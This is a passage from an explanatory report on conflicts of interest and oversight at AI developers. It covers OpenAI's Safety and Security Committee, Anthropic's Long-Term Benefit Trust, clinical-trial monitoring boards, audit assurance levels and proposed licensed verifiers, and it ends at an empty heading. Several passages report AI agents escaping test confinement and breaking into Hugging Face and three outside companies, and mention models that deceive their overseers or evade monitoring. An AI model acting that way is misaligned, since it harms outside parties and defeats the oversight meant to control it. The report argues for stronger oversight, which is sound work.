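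In May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked OpenAI for its conflict-of-interest policies, the audit committee's papers and a briefing by 22 May, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI’s Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*. No result of that inquiry seems to have become public.

A group of Republican state attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's conflicts before OpenAI sold shares. Hindustan Times names six states, while Investor.bg names ten. The commission declined to comment. Both efforts cited the Journal's reporting and came during Musk's trial. Comer had supported Musk's work for the Trump administration, and critics of Musk say he and other rivals are trying to turn regulators against OpenAI. This context is a reason to treat the letters'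 language with caution, but it doesn't change the figures shown in court.

The trial did not settle whether Altman had behaved properly. On 18 May a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. The separate question of whether OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law when they raised money remained open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

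The fullest public account of Altman's holdings came from a competitor's failed lawsuit, which strengthens the case for compulsory disclosure. If OpenAI had to publish its executives' outside interests every year, the public would not depend for this information on a rival with the money and motive to sue.

### When the conflict is the whole job

A stake in OpenAI itself is much harder to manage. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, has a stake that was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. At that size, a 1% change in OpenAI's value changes his stake by about $300 million. It is probably worth more now, because OpenAI's valuation rose from $852 billion in the spring to $1.25 trillion in November, the figure given in HotNews.ro's *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman*. If Brockman's percentage has stayed the same, his stake would be worth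 about $44 billion.

Many decisions an executive makes about OpenAI's main models could plausibly change its value by 1%, such as delaying a release, rating a model Critical or telling an interviewer that the next one frightens him. Brockman can recuse himself from decisions about a contract with a supplier he part-owns, but he can't recuse himself from OpenAI's main product and still help to run the company. Sacks had a similar problem in government, and the White House dealt with it by granting him a waiver.

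A company could try a narrower recusal, in which executives with large stakes keep running the business but someone else decides whether a model has passed its safety tests. Fellow founders are poor substitutes. Brockman would not be neutral even on some of Altman's outside deals, because he has an interest in Altman's fund. Directors without equity are the obvious candidates, but whether they can refuse a release depends more on their powers than on any recusal rule.

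Selling the shares would remove the financial part of the conflict, but a founder's sale can alarm investors, and a private executive does not get the tax deferral that a federal official can. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what it holds, does not help at first, because the owner knows what went in. Federal ethics rules therefore treat the original assets as a source of conflict until the trustee has sold all or nearly all of them.

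### Stepping aside in practice

People in AI sometimes give up a role because of a possible conflict. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 over a conflict with Tesla, his car company, which was doing its own AI work. Jason Matheny, who heads the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises governments, left Anthropic's LTBT in December 2023 to pre-empt possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left the trust in April 2024 to become head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

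Christiano has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its SSC. According to Financial News (2026), he had designed and run the government's tests of leading companies' models. He remains a senior technical adviser to the government but will recuse himself from work related to OpenAI, including evaluations of its models.

His career is a good argument for recusal, since a flat ban on outside ties would have made him choose between the government and OpenAI. But recusal also means the government loses one of its most experienced evaluators whenever it tests a model from OpenAI, one of the most important developers. Recusal from OpenAI matters may not remove the whole conflict either, because a harsh evaluation of a Google or Anthropic model could help OpenAI win customers. A strict rule would keep him out of those tests too, leaving him little to evaluate.

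The departures from the LTBT avoided a conflict, but the trust also lost two people who knew AI policy and safety well. Matheny and Christiano were two of its five original trustees, and both had left within eight months of Anthropic announcing their names. A body that needs expert members without competing ties has to choose from a small group, and to find replacements quickly when a member's other work changes.

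### Owning no shares, or giving them away

Altman's position might look like a solution, since he runs OpenAI without owning part of it. He told Vanity Fair in October 2026 that the company's mission would come before its share price, and that if the price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). A chief executive with $30 billion in shares would find that harder to say and would be less convincing.

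But Altman still has other financial interests, and having no equity in OpenAI makes some of them more worrying. His salary is about $76,000 a year, while deals with OpenAI can add billions to the value of his outside companies. The attorneys general made this point when they wrote that his interests had "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance". Boards of public companies usually deal with this problem by paying executives in shares and barring them from large outside stakes. Altman now regrets turning down equity, and NDTV Profit reports that he called the decision a "big trust-destroying thing".

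However, the usual corporate remedy would make the safety conflict worse. If OpenAI gave Altman a large block of shares and made him sell his stake in Helion, he would have less reason to favour Helion, which is what worries investors, but more reason to release a model of borderline safety, which is the greater danger to the public. A high cash salary, combined with a ban on outside stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI, would serve both investors and the public.

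Anthropic's founders have kept their shares and pledged most of them to charity. A founder who holds 240 million shares and keeps 20% of them outside the pledge still gains $48 million from each one-dollar rise in the share price. This may affect the founder's judgment less than the sum implies, because someone who already has billions may care little about a few million more. But a founder who believes the donations will save lives also has a moral reason to want a high share price, and may find it easier to act on that reason than on greed.

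A founder who pledges to donate shares also still owns them until the transfer, and can keep some control over them afterward. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that, according to exhibits to Anthropic's prospectus, Amodei votes shares that belong to two charities. Founders would have less of a conflict if they irrevocably transferred the shares to an independent trustee, who would vote them and sell them on a schedule fixed in advance. The founders would then gain nothing from those shares and could not time a release or a public warning to suit a sale.

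## The case for a veto inside the company

If executives like Brockman can't recuse themselves from the main product, someone else could still have the power to overrule them. Supporters of an internal veto would give the final decision on safety to a body within the company's structure whose members have the same information as the executives but gain nothing from a release. The executives would still run the business and argue for their launch dates, but they could not release a model if this body objected.

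A veto inside the company applies to every release, whereas Altman's recusals covered one deal at a time. As with other internal checks, the people who hold it can see unpublished test results and act quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up a body of roughly this kind, though only OpenAI's can stop a release directly.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2024 it planned to free its commercial business from the non-profit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise charities. After a year of negotiation, OpenAI kept the business under the control of the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. In a memorandum of 27 October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for a list of commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's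 *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), published a day later, contains a similar list.

Under these agreements, the foundation's board alone appoints the commercial company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself. On questions of safety and security, the commercial directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, and it means directors cannot argue that they are obliged to consider profit when a release might be dangerous.

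The SSC belongs to the foundation, not to the commercial company. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and the agreements call for a contract that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the model is below the company's own risk thresholds.

Suppose OpenAI's tests put a model just under the "High" level for biological risk, and Altman approves the launch. If the SSC thinks the tests were too easy, it can order harder ones or stop the launch, without having to show that anyone broke the Preparedness Framework. Executives therefore can't bypass the committee by writing lenient thresholds.

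The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He cannot sit on the commercial board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives whatever its directors receive. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, its other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Christiano joined two years later.

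In early September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the commercial board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring. Both states had required a second such director within a year. Christiano seems to meet that condition, since Stokel-Walker reports that he is only a non-voting observer on the commercial board.

The overlap matters because a director who helped plan the revenue from a launch may later have to decide, as an overseer, whether to allow it. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in 2026, and Not For Private Gain points out that each is chief executive of a company that OpenAI features on its website as a customer. The memorandum requires directors on both boards to take annual training on where their duties lie. This seems a weak answer to the problem, since the commercial company's own compliance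 officer provides the training, together with outside lawyers.

The foundation's stake in OpenAI is a further complication. It was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, according to KPBS (2025), and would be worth about $325 billion at November's valuation. At that valuation, a delay that took 1% off OpenAI's value would cost the foundation more than $3 billion. Kolter and Christiano would not have received any of that money personally, but both help govern a charity whose grants depend on it.

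The agreements could also change. California must get 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or gives up its special voting rights, and advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority. But notice only gives the state time to object. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the deal if its structure hindered a share sale at a good price. Altman has postponed that sale, so the question has not yet come up.

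### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The law makes directors of public benefit corporations answer only to shareholders, a problem Anthropic's founders wanted to solve. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company presented the trust as a way to make directors accountable to others as well.

The trust acts through a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder matters. The share lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders' voting majority decides the other three seats. Mowshowitz describes one of the trust's four seats as "trickier" than the rest, which matters because the trust's majority on the board is a single seat.

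The trustees have no direct say over a release. If they thought Amodei was about to launch a dangerous model, they would first have to persuade their four directors to intervene. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could then vote to stop the launch or dismiss him. An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust could not itself remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the prospectus has not changed this. The process is slower than a product launch, so the trust is better suited to correcting a gradual loss of caution than to blocking one bad decision.

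The trustees are more independent than most of OpenAI's overseers, because none of them may have a financial stake in Anthropic. The trust is meant to have five members. The founders helped select the first group. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The trust now appoints its own members. In January 2026 it chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026). Its newest member is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, according to Anthropic.

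The trustees have long experience of institutions under pressure, but fewer of them have tested AI models. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, comes from global health. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Since Christiano left in 2024, the trustees have probably had to rely more on what the company's staff tell them about technical risk.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the board's nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according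 to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

### Who can overrule the trust

Critics have argued for years about whether shareholders could get rid of the trust. The blog AI Lab Watch warned in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on terms the company had not published. As late as June 2026, Fortune wrote that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. But *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on the company's charter before its share sale, concludes that the Class T share lasts until the trust chooses to convert it, and that Anthropic cannot take away its powers before then.

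Both readings may have been right, since a charter can protect the powers of a share while a separate agreement governs the trust that holds it. In that case, investors could have changed the trust without changing the share's powers.

The share sale moved this power closer to management. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees' say in this presumably comes from the new Class E shares, which go to staff other than the co-founders and carry votes on a few special matters but no right to profits. Employees receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

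There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Trustees can make mistakes, and a company might need a way to remove a trust that had become incompetent or that outsiders had captured. Employees who have given away much of their wealth are more likely than a hedge fund to care about the mission. Requiring two groups to agree also makes an override harder.

The trust is supposed to restrain the founders, but the employees work for them, and most employees probably still own shares that would rise in value after a successful release. If the trustees clashed with a popular chief executive, the staff might well side with him, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. Trustees who expect to lose a dispute may be reluctant to start one.

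The founders' voting share and the employees' Class E shares will eventually expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. If he is right, the trust will be strongest after the executives with the largest conflicts of interest have left.

A paper described in Fortune judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but conceded that it had not solved the underlying tension. OpenAI's structure seems better for the narrower purpose of stopping a dangerous release, because the SSC can act on the model itself without a change of directors. Anthropic's advantage is that its overseers don't also sit on the commercial board.

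### How clinical trials do it

Drug trials have used independent monitors for decades. Before a large trial begins, its sponsor, usually a drug company, appoints a data monitoring board. The board's members are doctors and at least one statistician, none of whom has a financial interest in the drug. They agree with the sponsor on a charter that sets out when they will examine the results and how large a difference between the groups would justify stopping the trial.

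The trial assigns patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment, and neither the patients, their doctors nor the sponsor's managers know who is getting which. At each planned review, a statistician who works separately from the trial team gives the board the results for each group. Board members may discuss recruitment and data quality with the sponsor, but they send its staff out before discussing whether the drug is helping or harming people. They then advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. If it is to continue, they normally don't reveal the figures.

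The stopping rule has to account for repeated looks at the data. If a board checks a useless drug five times, and each time treats a result with a 5% chance of arising by luck as proof, it has about a 14% chance of a false finding overall. Boards therefore usually demand much stronger evidence at early reviews, though many require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than to declare success.

Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a drug meant to raise "good" cholesterol, shows what a monitoring board can achieve. All of the roughly 15,000 participants also received an established statin. On 30 November 2006 Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, praised the drug to investors. Two days later the board reported that 82 people taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 taking only the statin, and advised stopping. If the drug made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about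 seven times in a thousand. Pfizer ended the trial the same day, and its shares fell by roughly a tenth when the market reopened.

Kindler had a strong financial incentive to interpret the results favorably, but he had not seen them, so he wasn't concealing the death count when he made his optimistic public statements, which turned out to be wrong.

| | Data monitoring board | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's LTBT |
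|---|---|---|---|
| Members' other interests | None in the drug or its maker | Kolter and Christiano are not commercial directors; the other members named in 2024 sat on both boards | No financial stake in the company |
| Who chooses the members | The sponsor | The foundation's board | The current trustees |
| Who sees the results first | The board and its statistician | The company's staff and executives | The company's staff and executives |
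| Rule for stopping | In a charter, before the trial begins | The company's thresholds, which the SSC can go beyond | None for a particular release |
| Power | Advises the sponsor to stop | Can halt a release | Can replace four of seven directors |
| Who else hears of a safety decision | Usually the regulator and ethics committees | No general duty to tell outsiders | No general duty to tell outsiders |

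The data monitoring board has less formal power than the SSC, since a sponsor can reject its advice. The sponsor also picks and pays its members. But a company that continued a trial after a warning about deaths would have to answer to ethics committees and a regulator, either of which could stop the trial. The board also doesn't depend on managers for its information, while the SSC and the LTBT largely do.

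AI companies can't copy all of this. A drug trial has a comparison group and counts events such as deaths, whereas a test of a model's hacking ability measures a skill. Someone must still judge how much harm could follow, so it would be hard to write a statistical stopping rule. Developers also need test results to fix their models, so they can't stay blind throughout development. But companies could copy the order of reporting for the last round of tests before a release, with evaluators sending the full results to the overseers no later than to the chief executive.

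### Removal protection, staff and publication

Legal scholars have looked to government for ways to strengthen internal overseers. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, used the Federal Reserve as one model. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and it funds itself from interest on securities rather than from Congress. These protections make it hard for a president to force the Fed to stimulate the economy before an election.

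Caputo proposed similar protections for OpenAI's testing team and its Safety Advisory Group. The board would ratify members' appointments, and members would report directly to the board. They would be protected from removal and paid from a fund that did not depend on the company's growth. Caputo wrote before the 2025 restructuring, but the weakness he identified remains. The board still relies on information from people the chief executive chose.

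If an evaluator found, weeks before a model's launch, that it gives useful help with a chemical weapon, a manager who disliked the finding could at present move her to other work. With removal protection, the manager would have to give the board a good reason and get its agreement. Members of the advisory group would also need terms longer than one year, because otherwise a chief executive could decline to renew a difficult member's term.

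Caputo accepted that these measures would slow companies down and take resources from useful products. Protection from removal can also keep a poor evaluator in the job. He thought the measures were worthwhile despite these drawbacks, but did not think internal bodies could replace external regulation.

The SSC's lack of staff may be easier to fix. Its members serve part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people for its grant-making. California's memorandum gives the foundation a right to reasonable help from the company's employees and access to the company's models and research, all free of charge. If the foundation and the company disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The committee could already use this right, but borrowed staff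 would depend on the company for their careers, so it would do better to hire its own.

Even a well-staffed committee can't act on incidents it isn't told about. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about these earlier warnings. If evaluators and security staff had to report serious incidents directly to the committee, managers could no longer decide which ones it hears about.

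Kolter has testified that the SSC formally asked for two delays, but OpenAI has not said when or why. Not For Private Gain calls for the company to publish those details in its annual report on its mission, along with the contract that defines which decisions count as "safety and security". Publishing both would let outsiders judge whether the veto is real. If OpenAI reads that phrase narrowly, the approval right could cover much less than it seems to.

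Companies can object that such reports would expose security weaknesses, and that committee members may speak less freely if they expect their reasons to be published. A committee could answer most of these objections by publishing its decision and a short explanation without technical details. Christiano seems to accept the need for outside evidence. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that his joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices and that the world should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

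### The directors' duty to monitor

Delaware law already gives directors a reason to want this information. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court considered the case of Blue Bell Creameries, which made little besides ice cream. In 2015, its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report such problems.

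Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers had regularly briefed the board on operations. The court held that this was not enough, because directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring a risk so central to the business. The ruling let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed, and the case later settled for $60 million. In 2021 a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing's board after two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people.

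Dangerous model behaviour is arguably as central a risk for an AI developer as contamination is for an ice-cream maker. A board that never asked about safety tests, or had no way to learn of a failed one, would be taking a legal risk. The directors' duty therefore supports Caputo's proposal for direct reporting and gives them a personal reason to insist on it.

But directors are liable only if they act in bad faith, for example by making no effort to monitor or by knowingly ignoring warnings. If they read an alarming report, discuss it honestly and approve the release anyway, a court will probably not second-guess them. Judges have also applied the duty to monitor mainly to breaches of law, and are reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risks. AI statutes therefore matter even for internal oversight. OpenAI can face penalties under California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, if it fails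 to follow its own Frontier Governance Framework, so its directors have a clearer duty to monitor compliance with that document than with a purely voluntary promise.

Like Delaware's rules on insider deals, these lawsuits protect shareholders, not the public. Shareholders bring them on the company's behalf to recover the company's losses, so people harmed by a model could not use them to claim compensation.

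## The case for outside evaluators and auditors

Outsiders can't verify whether OpenAI's SSC does its job well, because its members see the evidence in private and have no general duty to explain their decisions. Supporters of outside evaluation think a claim about a model's safety is credible only if it has been checked by someone who has access to the evidence, the skill to interpret it and no stake in the result.

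An outside check loses most of its value if the evaluator lacks access, skill or financial independence. A professor who can use only the public chatbot can't learn how the developer tested it. An accounting firm could read every file and still not notice that a test for biological weapons was too easy. A former employee may have the access and the skill, but also own shares that would lose value if the findings were bad.

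Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, base their argument on the hacking incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies, but Anthropic found out only months later, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face. If either company had kept quiet, they argue, no independent institution would have discovered what happened. This seems right about Anthropic, but less so about OpenAI, because Hugging Face's own security team had noticed the intrusion. Still, victims are a poor substitute for auditors because they can report only the attacks they detect on their own systems.

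### What an audit would check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme. It defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. If a company says its model passed a set of biological-weapons tests, the auditor checks that the company ran the tests as described, then assesses whether they were good enough to support the conclusion.

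They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still miss the danger. The public version of a model may have strong safeguards while a version with fewer safeguards runs inside the company. According to Freedman and Hadfield, the models involved in the Hugging Face attack included one that OpenAI was still testing, so an audit of released products alone would have missed part of the risk.

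The scheme has four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to put in an audit.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one model, with safeguards on or off, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
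| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Internal safety documents, samples of test logs, past incidents and staff from several departments | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, safety-related internal messages, and major decisions as the company makes them | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment itself |
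| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus checks on the computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In the earlier example, a product team reruns a biological test until the score falls below the threshold. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says about its own testing and might see only the final score. An AAL-2 auditor would have a good chance of catching the selective reporting, because they would repeat a sample of the company's tests and read some of the logs.

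Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they thought the two higher levels were not yet feasible. Cost is a minor obstacle at the lower levels, since a million-dollar audit is a trivial expense for a company as rich as Anthropic. The more serious objection is that any auditor with deep access could leak a model or have it stolen from them. The proposed answer is for auditors to work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and to face penalties if they mishandle secrets. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst and say so in the report, as financial auditors do.

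### The test of independence

Under this scheme, an auditor must have no direct financial stake in the company and must not depend on it for a large part of its income. The auditor's fee can't depend on the findings, and it must keep auditing separate from consulting. A developer's own internal audit team, which Schuett proposed as a third line of defence, would not count as an outside check, however well it is run.

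The income rule is harder to meet than it sounds because there are only a handful of leading developers. Other professions treat it as a concern when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If an audit firm worked only for frontier developers and charged them all the same, it would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, although firms could also take on other kinds of client.

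They add several safeguards for conflicts that remain:

- Public registers would list auditors' affiliations and financial interests.
- Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction. An evaluator who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason to be agreeable now.
- Limits on other paid work would stop a firm from going easy on a $1 million audit to protect a $10 million consulting contract with the same client.

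The scheme allows exceptions where experts are scarce. The lead auditor may not hold shares in the company, but other team members may if they disclose them. A recent employee could do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it. These exceptions seem sensible, partly because former staff of a private company such as OpenAI may find it hard to sell their shares quickly. Selling should become easier for former Anthropic staff now that the company's shares trade publicly.

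AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends as a baseline for contracts, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and says payment must not depend on results. Under its minimum working conditions, evaluators should be able to ask the model any question, have enough time and computing power to explore what they find, and control their methods and how they present the results.

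AEF-1 applies to individual evaluations. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) ask whether an evaluator could keep working without the goodwill of whoever supplies its models and computers. Their framework covers who controls the tests and infrastructure, the terms on which evaluators get access, and whether that access is adequate. An evaluator is independent if it can choose what to test, publish without restriction, keep evaluating successive models, and look for serious faults without risking its access.

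They applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects and to three international exercises in which government institutes tested models together. In one of these exercises, Kenyan researchers devised tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran a model. Evaluators who designed tests without controlling the infrastructure had partial independence at most. That finding follows partly from how the framework defines independence. The African projects also faced shortages that a well-funded evaluator in London or California does not, but even a well-funded outside evaluator does not control access to an unreleased model.

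### How three evaluators work

METR, the non-profit that had doubts about Anthropic's new policy, relies on donations and does not charge developers for its evaluations. It has accepted free model access and usage credits. Adan and colleagues would count the donations as resources that METR controls, but the credits as only partly under its control, because a developer can withdraw them.

Evaluators may give up the final say over publishing their findings in exchange for better access, as METR did when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI let METR test the model before release and shared confidential information about it, without which METR would have had to guess at facts about the model that affected its conclusions. METR disclosed that, in return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report.

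Apollo Research, a British group that tests whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them, is funded by grants and commercial work. The public often learns of its findings from a system card written by the model's developer, although Apollo also publishes its own papers.

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so no developer can cut its budget. It has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and has sometimes received details of their safeguards that few outsiders get. But the institute is not a regulator, its access depends on voluntary agreements, and it does not publish everything it finds. The British government, which runs the institute, also wants AI companies to invest in the country, and signed cooperation agreements with both developers in 2025. This gives the government a mild conflict of interest, much weaker than that of a contractor whose next fee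 depends on the client.

The institute is the hardest of the three for a developer to influence through money, but all three need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluations are done under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that companies sometimes do not name the evaluator. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements. It says that it offers to pay outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results.

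The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was done on similar terms. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, examine what its agents had done, and their reports came out on 26 August 2026 along with OpenAI's own. METR described its investigation as brief, but it covered the agents' reasoning, which no outsider could have studied without OpenAI's records. The company deserves credit for opening them, and the reports gave the public an account that did not come from OpenAI alone. But the outsiders arrived after the attack. An evaluator working inside OpenAI in June, when its staff first linked suspicious activity to the tests, would have had no stake in continuing them and might have objected.

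### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, whatever its competitors did, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman said the same month that OpenAI would match the commitment.

On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus now includes its promise. This gives the promise somewhat more weight than an essay would, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, so no comparable document supports its pledge. Neither promise gives an outsider the right to enter if the company changes its mind. The White House Accord's timetable does not guarantee lasting access either, because a company could meet the 31 December deadline by hiring an auditor for an AAL-1 audit that lasts only a few weeks.

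An embedded evaluator would be closest to AAL-3, in which auditors stay for years, can examine anything that concerns them and watch major decisions as they happen. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the company to pay the auditors. An evaluator who spends three years in OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's payroll may come to think like a colleague, and would risk losing a good salary by raising problems.

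### Licensed verifiers

Under voluntary arrangements, the developer decides whether anyone checks its work and on what terms. Some proposals would instead have governments license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to judge AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to Dean Ball, whose version is "private governance". Fathom, a non-profit whose chief executive is Andrew Freedman, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

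The government would decide what outcome it wants, such as a low risk of catastrophe, and license several verifiers with different ways of checking for it. Supporters think legislators understand frontier models too poorly to write detailed rules, which would soon be out of date anyway. Competing verifiers could hire technical experts and change their tests as the models changed. Officials would then only need to judge whether the verifiers were doing their job.

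The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with Democrats among its co-sponsors. In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill contains two separate checks.

The first is a yearly audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework. It applies to developers that have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

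The second check applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They must retain a licensed IVO, which assesses whether the framework itself is good enough. If a company set its threshold for biological risk so high that no model could reach it, and then followed that rule, it would pass the first audit, but the IVO could call the threshold inadequate and recommend a lower one. The IVO must also look at models the company uses only internally.

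IVOs would report at least every six months to the company and, at the same time, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so executives could not edit bad news before the government saw it. Similarly, a drug trial's monitoring board gets its results without going through the sponsor's managers.

IVOs would apply a looser standard, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who believes a model will help cure cancer could accept a substantial chance of disaster, while one who doubts it would accept very little. This gives verifiers wide discretion, which makes any conflict of interest they have more serious.

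California's SB 813 is much weaker. The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that it became Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026 on 9 September, and Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* confirms that the governor signed it. AI Frontiers wrote that the bill had failed, perhaps partly because its best-known provision did. That provision, in an early version of the bill, would have had courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. A hospital suing over an AI-assisted attack would have had to overcome that presumption.

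The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says only that an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence, and it does not require any developer to hire an IVO. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the requirements for designation, so the first designated IVOs may be more than a year away.

A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Legislative summaries at CalMatters say it bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and from auditing a company if a financial or business tie could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. These rules are close to what Brundage and colleagues proposed, but they apply only when a company chooses to be audited or another law requires it.

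Both Californian laws follow advice that the governor commissioned. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called for third-party evaluation and for safe harbours, meaning legal protection for researchers who probe models in good faith. SB 813 contains no such protection, so a researcher who tests a model without the developer's permission and finds a dangerous flaw may still risk a lawsuit or the loss of access.

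Other states are trying their own versions. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that creates a multi-year pilot in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification by an IVO would help a company in court but not shield it completely. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that lawmakers in Illinois and New York were considering yearly outside audits for frontier developers.

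### Who picks and pays the verifier

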